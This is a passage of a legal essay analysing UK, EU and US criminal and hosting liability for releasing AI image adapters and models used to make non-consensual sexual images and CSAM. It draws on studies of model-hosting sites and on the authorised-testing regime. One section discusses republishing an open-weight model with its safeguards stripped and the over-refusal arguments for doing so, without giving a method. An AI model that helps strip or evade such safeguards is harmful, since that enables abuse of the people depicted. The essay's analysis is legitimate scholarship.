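Suppose all six tests applied to the same offence, supplying a tool for making sexual images of a person without her consent, and the prosecution had to prove fault. The table shows roughly how strong its case would be against the person who posted Release A, the adapter trained on photographs of one named woman and tagged with sexual terms. Each column after the first changes a single fact. In the last column, the woman writes to the releaser to say that she never agreed and that people are using the file to make nudes of her. The releaser reads the message and leaves the file up.

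| Fault element | As posted | Sexual tags removed | "No misuse" notice added | Payment taken | Complaint ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole intent | Weak | Very weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Intention | Fair | Very weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Knowledge of design | Strong | Very weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Belief in likely use | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Very strong |
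| Cause to suspect | Very strong | Fair | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong |
| Reasonable person | Very strong | Fair | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong |

Removing the tags weakens the prosecution's case most, because an adapter labelled only with a woman's name could be for fan art. The prosecution would then have a fair case only under the two loosest tests, based on the site and the account's other uploads.

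Charging money does little to show what the releaser knew or intended, because people who sell harmless adapters also want to make money. Under the sole intent test, payment may even help the defence, because the releaser can argue that profit was a separate aim. A court might respond that profit was only the motive.

The complaint arrived after the upload, so it can't show what the releaser was thinking that day, and prosecutors would have to base the charge on downloads made after the complaint. For those, it is excellent evidence of what the releaser believed, and it rebuts any claim that she had agreed. It is weaker evidence of intention, because people also ignore messages out of laziness or indifference. The complaint would matter even more if the file had no sexual tags, because until it arrived the releaser could say they had imagined people making harmless pictures of her, such as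 in a spacesuit.

### What a model page can show

A model's page usually shows its name, tags, description and sample images, and often a trigger word, comments and a download count. Three studies of one large host measured how much of this information suggests a sexual purpose.

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity, which gave them almost 35,000 models with almost 15 million downloads in total. Of these models, 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy", and 2,975 had a tag identifying the person as a pornographic performer. More explicit tags were rare, with 77 models tagged "nude" and 46 tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work).

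The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, on this host and another. They identified 2,083 as models of real people, 96 per cent of them women, and found no suggestion that any of these people had consented.

The host prohibited sexual depictions of real people at the time, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit words, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many did. The same rule makes innocent sample images poor evidence of an innocent purpose, since an uploader who wanted to keep the page had to choose innocent ones. Some uploaders were more open. One came close to a confession by writing in the description that the training pictures were sexual and that the results tended to be sexual too.

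The tag "sexy" is weaker evidence of a releaser's knowledge or intent than it may appear. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied 231,252 models on the same host. Of the models tagged "woman", 21 per cent were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3 per cent of those tagged "man". The models of women included many invented characters, so uploaders seem to have used the tag at least as freely for women in general as for celebrities. Wagner and Cetinic think that popular tags probably help people find a model. A releaser could therefore say that they added the tag for exposure, although a prosecutor could ask what audience they hoped to attract to a model of a named woman.

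The name can be more revealing. Wagner and Cetinic had to turn disguised spellings of names back into ordinary letters before software could recognise the people depicted. A releaser who disguises a woman's name presumably expects somebody to object to the file, but they may expect an objection to any use of her likeness, sexual or not.

If the file still has a training record, the captions in it look like the best evidence of what the releaser knew or intended. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and found that about half of those with readable captions had at least one label from a sexual category. In about 5.6 per cent, the captions included words that usually refer to sexualised depictions of children.

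However, uploaders often leave the captions to an automatic program. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the type of program for about 11,000 models, and more than 70 per cent of these matched programs that take their vocabulary from an anime image site with many sexual labels. The releaser may never have read the captions, and the program may have got them wrong. The captions are therefore better evidence of what the pictures showed than of what the releaser knew. A sexual trigger word would be more useful to a prosecutor because the releaser probably chose it. The training pictures would be even more useful if police found them on the releaser's computer.

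### Prices and commissions

Hawkins and colleagues found that users had tipped the uploaders of the celebrity models about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents a model. This excludes payments made elsewhere, but it suggests that a law requiring proof of payment would miss most releasers.

A paid request is better evidence than a price because the buyer has written down what they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* analysed 4,847 such requests posted on the host between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers sorted the requests using a language model and the host's ratings of the example images, and a person then checked each one that seemed to involve somebody real. This check confirmed 323 requests involving real people, of which 289 were for women.

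Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual, so in most cases a jury could tell from the request whom the buyer wanted to depict, but not why. The researchers say they could study what people asked for, but not their motives or what they did with the results. To limit exposure to disturbing material, one person checked the labels instead of two working independently, so a few may be wrong.

Some requests would still be strong evidence against whoever filled them. In one, the requester said that the pictures were of his wife, which nobody could check, and he said so only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. A person who read that exchange and then supplied an adapter could hardly claim that consent had never come up. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported a request for an adapter of a private person with no significant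 public presence online. Fan art is a plausible reason to want an adapter of a film star, but not of a private person.

### What the page cannot prove

The page records what an account posted, but prosecutors must still show who was using the account. Uploaders can edit their pages, so investigators need a dated copy. A re-uploader may have copied the original description along with the file, in which case someone else wrote the sexual tags.

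The studies also don't establish what happened after the downloads. Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, so they cannot say how sexual or realistic the results are. The 15 million downloads they report could include repeat downloads by the same user and files that were never opened. A prosecutor who had to prove that misuse was likely could use the download count to show how many people might have misused the file, but not what proportion did.

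The strongest evidence of knowledge would probably come from the releaser's devices. Someone who had searched for nudes of the woman, discussed the adapter in private messages or tested it by making a sexual image of her would find it very hard to deny knowing what it was for. The releaser of Release A has made no such image, so prosecutors would rely much more on the page.

### Inferring knowledge from the goods

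American courts faced a similar problem with shops that sold equipment for taking drugs. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994). Lana Acty's company ran an Iowa shop called Forbidden Fruit, which sold pipes, scales and powders for diluting drugs, and advertised "Coke Kits". A federal law prohibited using the post or other interstate services in a scheme to sell drug paraphernalia, defined as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The law did not mention the seller's state of mind.

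The Court treated what the goods were and what Acty knew as separate questions. Some objects, such as bongs, have no realistic use except with drugs, so they are paraphernalia whatever the seller thinks. Scales and razor blades have ordinary uses, but those sold in a particular shop can become paraphernalia because of the instructions that come with them or how the shop displays them.

The prosecution must then prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs. It need not prove that she knew what any particular customer would do, or that she wanted anyone to take drugs. The Court refused to require such a purpose because a seller mainly wants to sell things. If purpose were necessary, she could escape liability by showing that she did not care how customers used the goods, and most releasers could make the same argument about their models and adapters.

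Release B, the model that undresses people in photographs, is similar to the bong, although it has a somewhat better claim to a lawful use. Release A is more like the razor blade, and its sexual tags correspond to the display. Acty later gave her shop the blander name World Wide Imports, but the stock and the advertisements were still evidence. Similarly, a neutral title on a model page would not help its releaser much if the rest of the account showed the model's purpose.

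Under the majority's test, whether an item is drug paraphernalia depends on what customers generally are likely to do with it. Justice Scalia thought instead that an item becomes paraphernalia if the seller intends customers to use it with drugs. In the majority's example, a customer's remark that a box of paper clips would be good for holding cannabis cigarettes does not make the box paraphernalia. By the same reasoning, one comment about making nudes would not turn an adapter trained on ordinary portraits into a tool for abuse. Fifty such comments would be evidence of its likely use, and a friendly reply from the releaser would be evidence that they knew about that use.

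The comparison works best for an account with dozens of sexual adapters, because Acty's business consisted largely of drug equipment. The Court acknowledged that applying the law to objects with several uses might raise more serious vagueness concerns. A hobbyist who has posted one ambiguous file is in a much better position than she was.

### Choosing not to know

A releaser might try to avoid knowledge by never looking at what they upload. English and American courts both limit this tactic, known as wilful blindness. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), which concerned premises used as an unlicensed sex establishment, the House of Lords said that a court may infer knowledge when a defendant deliberately shuts their eyes to the obvious.

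The US Supreme Court gave a more exact test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, choosing one sold abroad because it would have no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without saying it had copied the fryer. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent.

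Someone who re-uploads 500 files from an archive without opening them does not necessarily meet either test, because they may only be careless. But suppose a friend warns them that the archive is full of adapters for making sexual images of real women, and they respond by writing a script that uploads everything without showing them the titles. A jury could treat them as knowing what the files were, because they suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

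Wilful blindness can easily turn into a rule that treats people as knowing whatever they should have known. If a legislature wants to punish carelessness, it can use an objective test and set a lower maximum sentence, but courts should not reach the same result by stretching the meaning of "know".

### What a disclaimer is worth

Hawkins and colleagues found that some uploaders told users not to make sexual images but described no technical measure to stop them. Such a notice is easy to add. If the prosecution must prove intention, the defence can show the notice to the jury, and it may help if the rest of the page is innocent. It helps very little if the page also has sexual tags, just as Bryan Fleming's warning about unlawful use did little for him because he also advertised secret monitoring.

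A notice prohibiting abuse may even help the prosecution. Someone who writes "do not use this to make nudes of her" has thought about people doing so, and can no longer say that the possibility never occurred to them. The notice does not prove that they considered it likely. Courts should not treat every warning as an admission, because honest releasers would then stop writing them.

The best way to judge a disclaimer is probably by what the releaser did to support it. A releaser who deletes sexual comments and removes the file when the woman it imitates complains seems to have meant the warning, unlike one who leaves up a comment asking for more revealing results. Before releasing an adapter of a real person, the releaser can also ask for her permission and keep a record of her answer, and no notice can replace doing so.

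Standard notices are weaker evidence still, because the uploader may not have written them. On some requests for models of real people, the host displayed its own notice that only non-sexual images were allowed. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found this notice on 86 per cent of the non-sexual requests but only 58 per cent of the sexual ones. The notice makes it harder for anyone who filled the request to claim that they did not know the rule, but it is not evidence of the requester's sincerity.

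### When the defendant has to prove innocence

Legislatures can avoid some of these difficulties with a reverse burden, which makes the defendant prove a defence. Suppose a jury thinks a re-uploader is as likely as not to have known what was in a file. The jury must acquit if the prosecution has to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, but must convict if the defendant has to prove ignorance on the balance of probabilities.

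That result conflicts with the presumption of innocence, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires English courts to interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention where possible, though they do not strike down Acts of Parliament. They can sometimes "read down" a reverse burden, so that the defendant only has to produce some evidence to raise the issue, as with the offence covering templates for printed guns.

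In *R v Lambert* (2001), police found about two kilograms of cocaine in a man's bag. He had a defence if he proved that he neither knew nor suspected, and had no reason to suspect, that the bag contained drugs. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought it was unfair to make him prove this, because knowledge was central to whether he deserved blame and the maximum sentence was life imprisonment. They would have interpreted the law as requiring him only to raise evidence for the defence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. But his appeal failed because his trial had taken place before the Human Rights Act came into force.

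In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), by contrast, the House of Lords upheld the full burden of proof on the defendant. Sheldrake was drunk and in charge of a car, and had a defence if he proved that there was no likelihood of his driving it. The Lords reasoned that drunk drivers kill people, the maximum sentence was short, and he knew better than anyone whether he was likely to drive. In a terrorism case decided at the same time, however, a majority read down the burden on people accused of belonging to a banned organisation. Those defendants had to prove that they had taken no part in its activities while it was banned, which an innocent person might find almost impossible, and they faced up to ten years in prison.

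The reverse burden in section 66I will probably survive. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice are right that releasers can most easily show what precautions they took, and anyone who took precautions should have records of them. The defendant does not have to prove anything about their state of mind.

The outcome under section 46A is harder to predict. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires people who possess or supply a tool for making CSAM to prove their ignorance, much as the law in *Lambert* did. A conviction would also do lasting damage to an innocent person, even though the maximum sentence is five years rather than life.

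However, in *R v Williams* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld a full burden of proof on a man found with an imitation gun that someone could easily convert to fire real bullets. He had to prove that he did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that it was convertible. Judges may see models for making CSAM as similarly dangerous. The case for reading the burden down is strongest for a re-uploader with 500 unopened files, who would otherwise have to prove that they had never opened them. Reading it down would make almost no difference to a releaser who had written a description of what the model could do.

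## Legitimate uses and models released without safeguards

Some people build models that make sexual images, or images of a particular person, for lawful reasons. UK law gives those reasons little formal recognition. Section 66I makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of adults, but a defendant has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not consented. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds defences for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for people working for Ofcom, the online safety regulator. It has none for art, medicine or academic research as such. Someone who released a model for one of those reasons would mostly have to use the reason as evidence of how the release would look to a reasonable person, or of why their precautions were enough.

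### Which facts make a lawful purpose credible

An adult performer's consent does little to justify releasing an adapter that depicts her unless it covers the adapter itself. A film contract covers the scenes she agreed to perform, while an adapter lets strangers put her in scenes she would have refused. A studio would have a credible case if her contract described the adapter and named who could download it, and a stronger one if she advertised the file from her own account. Similar contracts would not help the releaser of Release B, the model that undresses people in photographs, because the performers who pose for its training pictures cannot consent for the people whose photographs users later upload.

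A releaser may argue that an adapter depicts a fictional character, so nobody exists to give or refuse consent. This argument is credible if the releaser trained the adapter on drawings and its output does not resemble a real person. It is much weaker for a film character, because an adapter trained on stills from the film reproduces the actress's likeness, whatever the file is called. For sexual images of child characters, the argument will be almost useless in England once section 46A, the offence on tools for making CSAM, comes into force, because that offence covers drawings and cartoons.

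For art, whether section 66I applies depends more on what the results look like than on their artistic merit. A purported intimate image has to appear to be a photograph or film, so an adapter that turns pictures of people into charcoal nudes falls outside the section. A photographer whose model makes realistic nudes would need other evidence of a legitimate use, such as signed agreements with life models or a body of earlier work. That evidence would not explain why the model could also produce nudes of a well-known singer who had never posed for the photographer.

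A surgeon might use software to show a patient how she could look after breast reconstruction. The software would make a realistic picture of a real woman's breasts, so it would probably count as a generator. If the hospital allowed its use only on staff computers and only for patients who had signed a consent form, a jury would be unlikely to convict. If an employee posted the same model on a public host, the medical reason for building it would not explain why strangers needed it.

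Researchers who build software to detect fake nudes need examples of fake nudes. They could rely on the defence for preventing or detecting crime, which is not limited to the police, but they would have to prove that this was their purpose. An approved research plan, secure storage and a working detector would help them do so. The defence also has to cover the specific act charged. Training a generator may have been necessary to build the detector, but publishing the generator rarely is, because other people can use the detector without it.

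### Reasonable steps when anyone can download the file

The word "all" makes the defence in section 66I demanding. The defence fails if the prosecution can point to one reasonable precaution that the releaser left out. Courts will probably weigh the seriousness of the risk against the burden of avoiding it, as the Court of Appeal did with the similar phrase "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a collapsed mine roadway.

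The most effective precaution is not to publish the file, but it is unclear whether a court could demand that. Parliament cannot have meant withholding to be necessary every time, because the defence is open to people who supply a generator, and nobody can supply one while withholding it. However, a person can keep the file and supply the generator as an online service. The defence suits that person much better, because they can block users and improve the filters after the launch. For Release B, a court could reasonably conclude that the releaser should have kept the file private, because a hobbyist loses very little by doing so and publishing it could greatly harm the people in the photographs.

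Gated access is a weaker precaution. The releaser makes people apply, give their names and accept conditions before they can download the model. This deters some abusers and leaves a record of who has the file, but a single recipient can make it public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Gating might still be enough for a surgical model that ten hospitals receive under contract, since each has a reason to protect it and something to lose, but not if the releaser approves anyone with an email address.

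Consent checks work only if somebody can enforce them. Someone releasing an adapter that generates images of one woman can ask her before publishing it, and that single check deals with most of the problem. A model that works on any photograph needs a new check for each picture. An online service could refuse a picture unless the person in it confirmed their consent, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can ignore the check.

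A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns to produce the harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from language models' training data. These models were much harder to retrain for harmful use than models with safeguards added later, although they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The experiment did not involve images, but it suggests that filtering can remain effective better than trained refusals do once the developer no longer controls the model.

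Filtering does much less for adapters. Release A is the sexually tagged adapter of one named woman. Even if its releaser had trained it only on ordinary portraits, people could still combine it with many base models to make nudes of her. With Release B, filtering out the nudes would remove the ability the releaser wanted the model to have.

The defence will therefore probably fail for most downloadable tools whose obvious purpose is making nude images of anyone. Publishers of general-purpose models will rarely need it. It matters most for products in between, such as the surgical model or a clothing app that shows people in underwear.

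### The technology testing defence

If a company tests whether its model can produce CSAM and the model does, the test has created an illegal image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) accepted that the law blocked companies from doing this testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

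Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test technology. The tests must investigate whether somebody made or adapted a model to produce prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects no one until ministers make regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorise particular testers, which does not need Parliament's approval. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees to cover their costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations can also make it an offence, punishable with a fine, for a tester to break the conditions.

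The UK government expects to authorise AI developers and child protection charities such as the IWF to test models, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. It can also authorise its own staff. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that testing could take place before a model's release. Testing then would do the most good for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights after release.

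Ministers originally planned a power limited to CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the wider version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images and advice on grooming techniques. Testers of language models also need the power, because the list of offences includes possessing written guidance on abusing children.

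The defence covers only people with an authorisation. A volunteer who maintains a free image model has as much reason to test it as a large company, but may not be able to afford the fees or meet conditions on secure storage. A university researcher who wants to make illegal images to train a detector might not be covered even with an authorisation, because training a detector is not obviously "testing technology" for either of the permitted purposes.

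These people could still rely on the separate defence in section 46A for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, but it covers only the tool. Under an older law, a person who makes an indecent image of a child must prove that making it was *necessary* for such a purpose. A researcher without authorisation might therefore have a defence for possessing a model but not for running it.

Tests with adult images are easier to do lawfully because a volunteer can consent to the picture. An outside group that audits image editors, such as AI Forensics, could ask its own staff to pose. Children cannot give that consent, so authorisation to test matters much more for CSAM.

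The list of offences includes section 46A and the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult, but not section 66I. This makes no difference in most tests, because downloading and running a nudification tool is not making or supplying one. It could matter if a testing company built such a tool to see how easily an offender could do so, or sent a copy to another laboratory. The company would then have to prove that it was preventing or investigating crime. Ministers can add section 66I to the list by regulation, and there seems little reason not to.

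None of this helps a person who publishes a model and invites the public to test it. An authorisation covers testing "activities", and ministers who attach conditions to a tester's computer would be unlikely to let the tester post the model online.

### Three people behind Release C

Release C, the general-purpose model republished without its safeguards, is the hardest case. People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model because they control the copies they download. Removing the safeguards and publishing the modified model are separate acts, and a person may do only one of them. The releaser of Release C did both, but the law could treat the two acts differently.

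The original developer published a model that refused at least some harmful requests. The developer probably knew that somebody would remove the safeguards, since this has happened to many popular open models, but knowing this is very different from wanting it. The developer's responsibility should depend mainly on whether its own precautions were sensible when it released the model.

Removing a model's safeguards in private harms nobody directly. A novelist may want help with a murder scene that the original model refuses to write, and a fraud investigator may want to see what a convincing scam looks like. If someone who removes the safeguards intends to use the model for a crime, the law on that crime will usually be enough. Publishing the altered model is different because it gives the model to people whose purposes the releaser does not know.

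A prosecutor then has to decide what crime the release prepares for. An article offence is normally tied to a specific one, such as fraud, computer misuse or making intimate images. Release C can help with all of these, as well as with tax returns and school essays. If the releaser promises on the model's page that it "never refuses", they evidently knew that it would answer criminal requests. But this does not show that they designed it for fraud any more than for hacking, and some people who read the page will want the model only for fiction.

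### Four laws applied to Release C

The Serious Crime Act 2007 deals best with uncertainty about which crime will be committed. Under section 46, the releaser need not know which of several offences the release will assist, though the indictment must name some of them. If 500,000 people download the model, most releasers would admit that at least one will use it for fraud. Section 46 could therefore cover Release C if a belief about downloaders as a group is enough.

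The original developer also believes that some people will use its model to commit crimes, as does a company that sells printers. The Act's defence of acting reasonably separates them from someone who releases a model with its safeguards removed. A developer that tested its model and added safeguards has a strong case. Someone who removed them would have to explain what good the release did that the original version could not. A research group that published the altered model with a study of how refusals work could give a respectable answer, but someone who advertised it to people "tired of being told no about scams" could not.

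Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which covers supplying hacking tools, liability depends on whether the releaser believed that misuse was "likely". Reading "likely" as applying to each copy separately usually protects general software, but it may protect Release C less well than the original because the two versions attract different people. Suppose the original has a million users, of whom 10,000 want help with hacking and 40,000 are annoyed that it refuses lawful requests. If only those 50,000 people switch to the altered version, the share who want to misuse it rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, and the true share would be hard to measure, but they show why the releaser cannot simply point to the original model's many honest users. However, 20 per cent is still well below 50 per cent, and the prosecution must prove what the releaser believed,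 not the actual share of users who want to misuse the model.

Section 66I probably would not apply if the page described Release C as a general model. It could apply if the releaser illustrated the page with nudes of real people, or posted the file in a forum where users asked for such images, because a reasonable person could then think the releaser was supplying a generator, even though the file was the same.

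The EU ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent could apply to Release C if the releaser commercially supplied a complete image system, but it does not cover a language model that only writes text. The ban also may not apply if one person removes the safeguards and an unconnected person publishes the result. A provider must have developed the system, or had it developed, and supplied it under their own name, and probably neither person has done both.

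The table assumes that the page is neutral and that nobody involved intends a crime.

| Law | Original developer | Person who removes the safeguards and keeps the model | Person who publishes the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious Crime Act, section 46 | Possible on the wording, but a strong defence | Not covered | Possible, and a weaker defence |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Unlikely | Not covered | Unlikely, but depends on "likely" |
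| Section 66I | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| EU ban | Not covered if its safeguards were adequate | Probably not covered | Possible for a complete image system supplied commercially |

### Do the UK's chatbot provisions cover downloadable models?

While passing the 2026 Act, Parliament came close to creating an offence that would have covered many language models. Baroness Kidron, the peer who wanted tougher rules on AI and child abuse, proposed making it a crime to "create, supply, or otherwise make available an AI chatbot" that produced certain content. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one version covered language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threats to national security, and encouragement of activity that threatens public safety. Supplying a chatbot that nobody had assessed for these risks would also have been an offence.

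The second part would have put the publisher of Release C at particular risk. A hobbyist who published an altered language model without a risk assessment could have been guilty even if the model never produced anything dangerous. The terms "supply" and "make available" are broad enough that it would have been risky to argue that a file of weights is not a chatbot until someone adds an interface.

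The House of Lords approved a set of chatbot offences on 18 March 2026, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains. The government opposed them because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online services responsible for reducing illegal content.

The provisions on AI services in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* only give ministers the power to amend the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) likewise describes the Act as laying the groundwork for regulating chatbots. Two other law firms' summaries, Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* and Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, report that the final Act created a chatbot offence. They appear to be mistaken, perhaps because they were based on the version that the Lords had approved.

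Ministers have not yet used the power. On 8 December 2026 they opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. xAI's chatbot, Grok, illustrates the gap in the law. Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had made, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Once the new rules apply, providers will have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom will be able to fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

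These rules will probably not apply to someone who only posts weights. The Act defines an AI service as "an internet service that is capable" of generating AI content, whereas a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer and doesn't need an internet connection. If another person lets visitors chat with Release C through a website, that person provides an AI service, but the releaser still does not.

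Ministers could argue that the power is wide enough to impose duties on people who publish models, because it also lets them change the Online Safety Act's definitions and reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content in general, without specifying that the content must come from an AI service. However, the Act specifically mentions duties only for providers of AI services, and a court might doubt that Parliament meant to regulate a hobbyist's upload without saying so.

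### Should publishing Release C be a crime?

Many would-be offenders lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards or would not make the effort. A person who publishes an altered model does that work for all of them. The release also makes the original developer's precautions much less useful, and nobody can reverse it. Lawful users would lose only some uses under a ban, because they could still use the original model for everything it does not refuse.

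Supporters of open weights often reply that people should be able to ask a model about their health or their divorce without sending the question to a company. This is a good reason to publish open weights, but it supports the altered version of Release C only when the original would refuse the question, because the original also runs on a private computer.

The argument from competition has a similar weakness. Small firms that cannot afford to train a large model can build products on an open one, and a rule that drove open models off the market would leave these firms dependent on a few large companies. Most of them could use the version with safeguards, but a few could not. For example, a firm that sells software for detecting abusive messages needs a model that will classify those messages without refusing. It can fairly claim a need to replace the developer's safeguards with its own,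 but it does not need to publish the modified model.

Over-refusal is a better argument, because it concerns the safeguards themselves. Röttger and colleagues tested for it in *XSTest* (2023) with harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program. One popular open model refused more than a third of them. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but developers may also deliberately make models refuse lawful requests, such as those for erotic fiction. Users may reasonably object to a company making that choice for them. A release that removed only refusals of lawful requests would be easier to defend than one that also removed refusals to help with fraud.

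Research is the most specific use for a model with its safeguards removed. Scientists compare versions with and without safeguards to learn how refusals work and how easily they fail, and they need a model that will produce harmful output to test the filters around it. Large laboratories can make such models themselves, but a graduate student may depend on someone else's public copy. Sharing copies with named researchers would meet much of this need, but it would exclude people without institutional backing.

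Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that governments should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. If twenty altered versions of a model are already available, a twenty-first adds very little risk. This is a sound objection to spending police time on the person who released the twenty-first, but it is less convincing as a defence, because every other releaser could make the same argument and criminal law does not normally excuse a supplier because the buyer could have gone elsewhere.

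On balance, publishing an altered general-purpose model should not be a crime by itself. The releaser may be careless about the consequences, but convicting people for that alone would also threaten researchers and people who simply dislike a company's rules. The law could instead target those who promote the model for a particular crime. US law already makes it an offence to advertise an ordinary device for secret eavesdropping, and a similar offence could cover someone who recommends Release C for making fake nudes of classmates or writing phishing emails. It would not cover releasers who avoided mentioning criminal uses, including some who wanted their models used for crime. Prosecutors could still charge those releasers with encouraging or assisting crime if their private messages revealed that intent.

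## Hosting sites and enforcement

The person who released a model may be impossible to trace, but the site that hosts it usually has an office, staff and income. The site can stop new downloads from its own pages by deleting the file. Regulators therefore have good reason to start with hosts, although the operators of a site with millions of files know very little about most of them. The UK, the EU and the US all protect hosts from some liability for what their users upload, each under different conditions.

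### The UK, EU and US rules

A site that lists Release B, the model that undresses people in photographs, is arguably offering to supply it, which is an offence under section 66I. Section 66K of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, added by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, exempts a host that stores a file for a user who is not acting under the host's authority or control. To qualify, the host must not have known at the time of the upload that the file was or contained a generator of fake intimate images, and must promptly remove the file or disable access to it once it does know. Section 46B is the corresponding exemption for tools for making CSAM, and will matter when section 46A comes into force.

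The host's exemption depends on what it actually knew, while the uploader's guilt depends on what a reasonable person would think. If someone posts Release B under a meaningless name, the uploader is probably guilty and the host is not. That changes when somebody sends the host a link and explains what the file does. It is enough that the host knows what the file is, even if it does not know the file is illegal, so it cannot wait for a court ruling. If the host leaves the file up, the prosecution must still prove the offence, but that would not be difficult for Release B after an accurate complaint.

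The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online platforms, has a similar rule. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. A complaint gives the host that knowledge if a diligent host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. If the EU ban on systems that generate intimate images covers only complete systems, a file of weights such as an adapter may not be illegal content, and a complaint about it would not oblige the host to do anything.

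The woman depicted in Release A, the adapter trained on her photographs and tagged with sexual terms, may have a better claim under data protection law. In *Russmedia* (2025), somebody had posted a false advertisement on a website offering a woman's sexual services. The EU's Court of Justice held that the website could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its data protection duties. A model page that puts a real woman's name beside sexual tags looks fairly similar, though the site in that case was a marketplace for advertisements.

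Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) gives hosts more protection. A website is generally not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided, even if it knowingly leaves that information up. The section does not block federal criminal charges, but Congress has not made it a crime to supply these tools. The section does override conflicting state laws. Minnesota's nudification law applies to anyone who controls a website, so a host sued under it would probably rely on Section 230 for models its users had uploaded.

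### Tagging, commissions and running the model

Many hosts label uploads automatically. If software tags a file "nude" and no employee reads the tag, the company probably lacks the knowledge that section 66K requires. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that automatically indexing and recommending uploads did not show that a platform knew about particular illegal ones. Under the Digital Services Act, hosts also do not lose their protection merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content. Section 66K has no such provision, so a cautious lawyer might advise a host not to look, but a court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if staff already suspected what they would find.

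Handling payments creates more legal risk for a host in the US than in the UK or EU. In the UK, a host that takes a commission when one user pays another for an adapter probably keeps its exemption, because the uploader is still not under its control. It would lose the exemption if it hired the uploader. EU law allows a host to charge fees, but in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) the Court of Justice held that a site could lose its protection by helping to promote particular offers. In the US, a federal judge held in *In re Apple Inc. App Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2022) that Section 230 did not block claims that Apple and other companies had processed payments for illegal gambling apps. A host that handles money for commissioned adapters might face the same argument.

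Some hosts move furthest from storage by running the model themselves, so that visitors use it in a web browser and the host's computers produce the picture. Section 66K protects "storing information", which does not naturally describe this, and under section 66I a generator can be a service. In the US, Section 230 does not protect a company that is partly responsible for creating the information. The host could reply that it only supplies computing power and that the developer and the user decide what the picture shows, but the host's machine still makes the picture. American courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a host in this position.

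A host that loses an exemption has not necessarily broken the law. For example, if it runs a general photo editor that can also undress people in images, a reasonable person might not think it is supplying the editor for that use.

### The study of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing open models, with more than 2.9 million in July 2026. It also offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. AI Forensics, a European non-profit group, found that seven editing models would undress a person on request. These models were among those used in the site's most prominent Spaces.

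The researchers collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent of these appeared to check the output for prohibited material, and none checked the user's text or image. Because the review could have missed safeguards inside the models, the researchers also tested nine leading image editors, using an AI-generated photograph of a woman and a six-word request.

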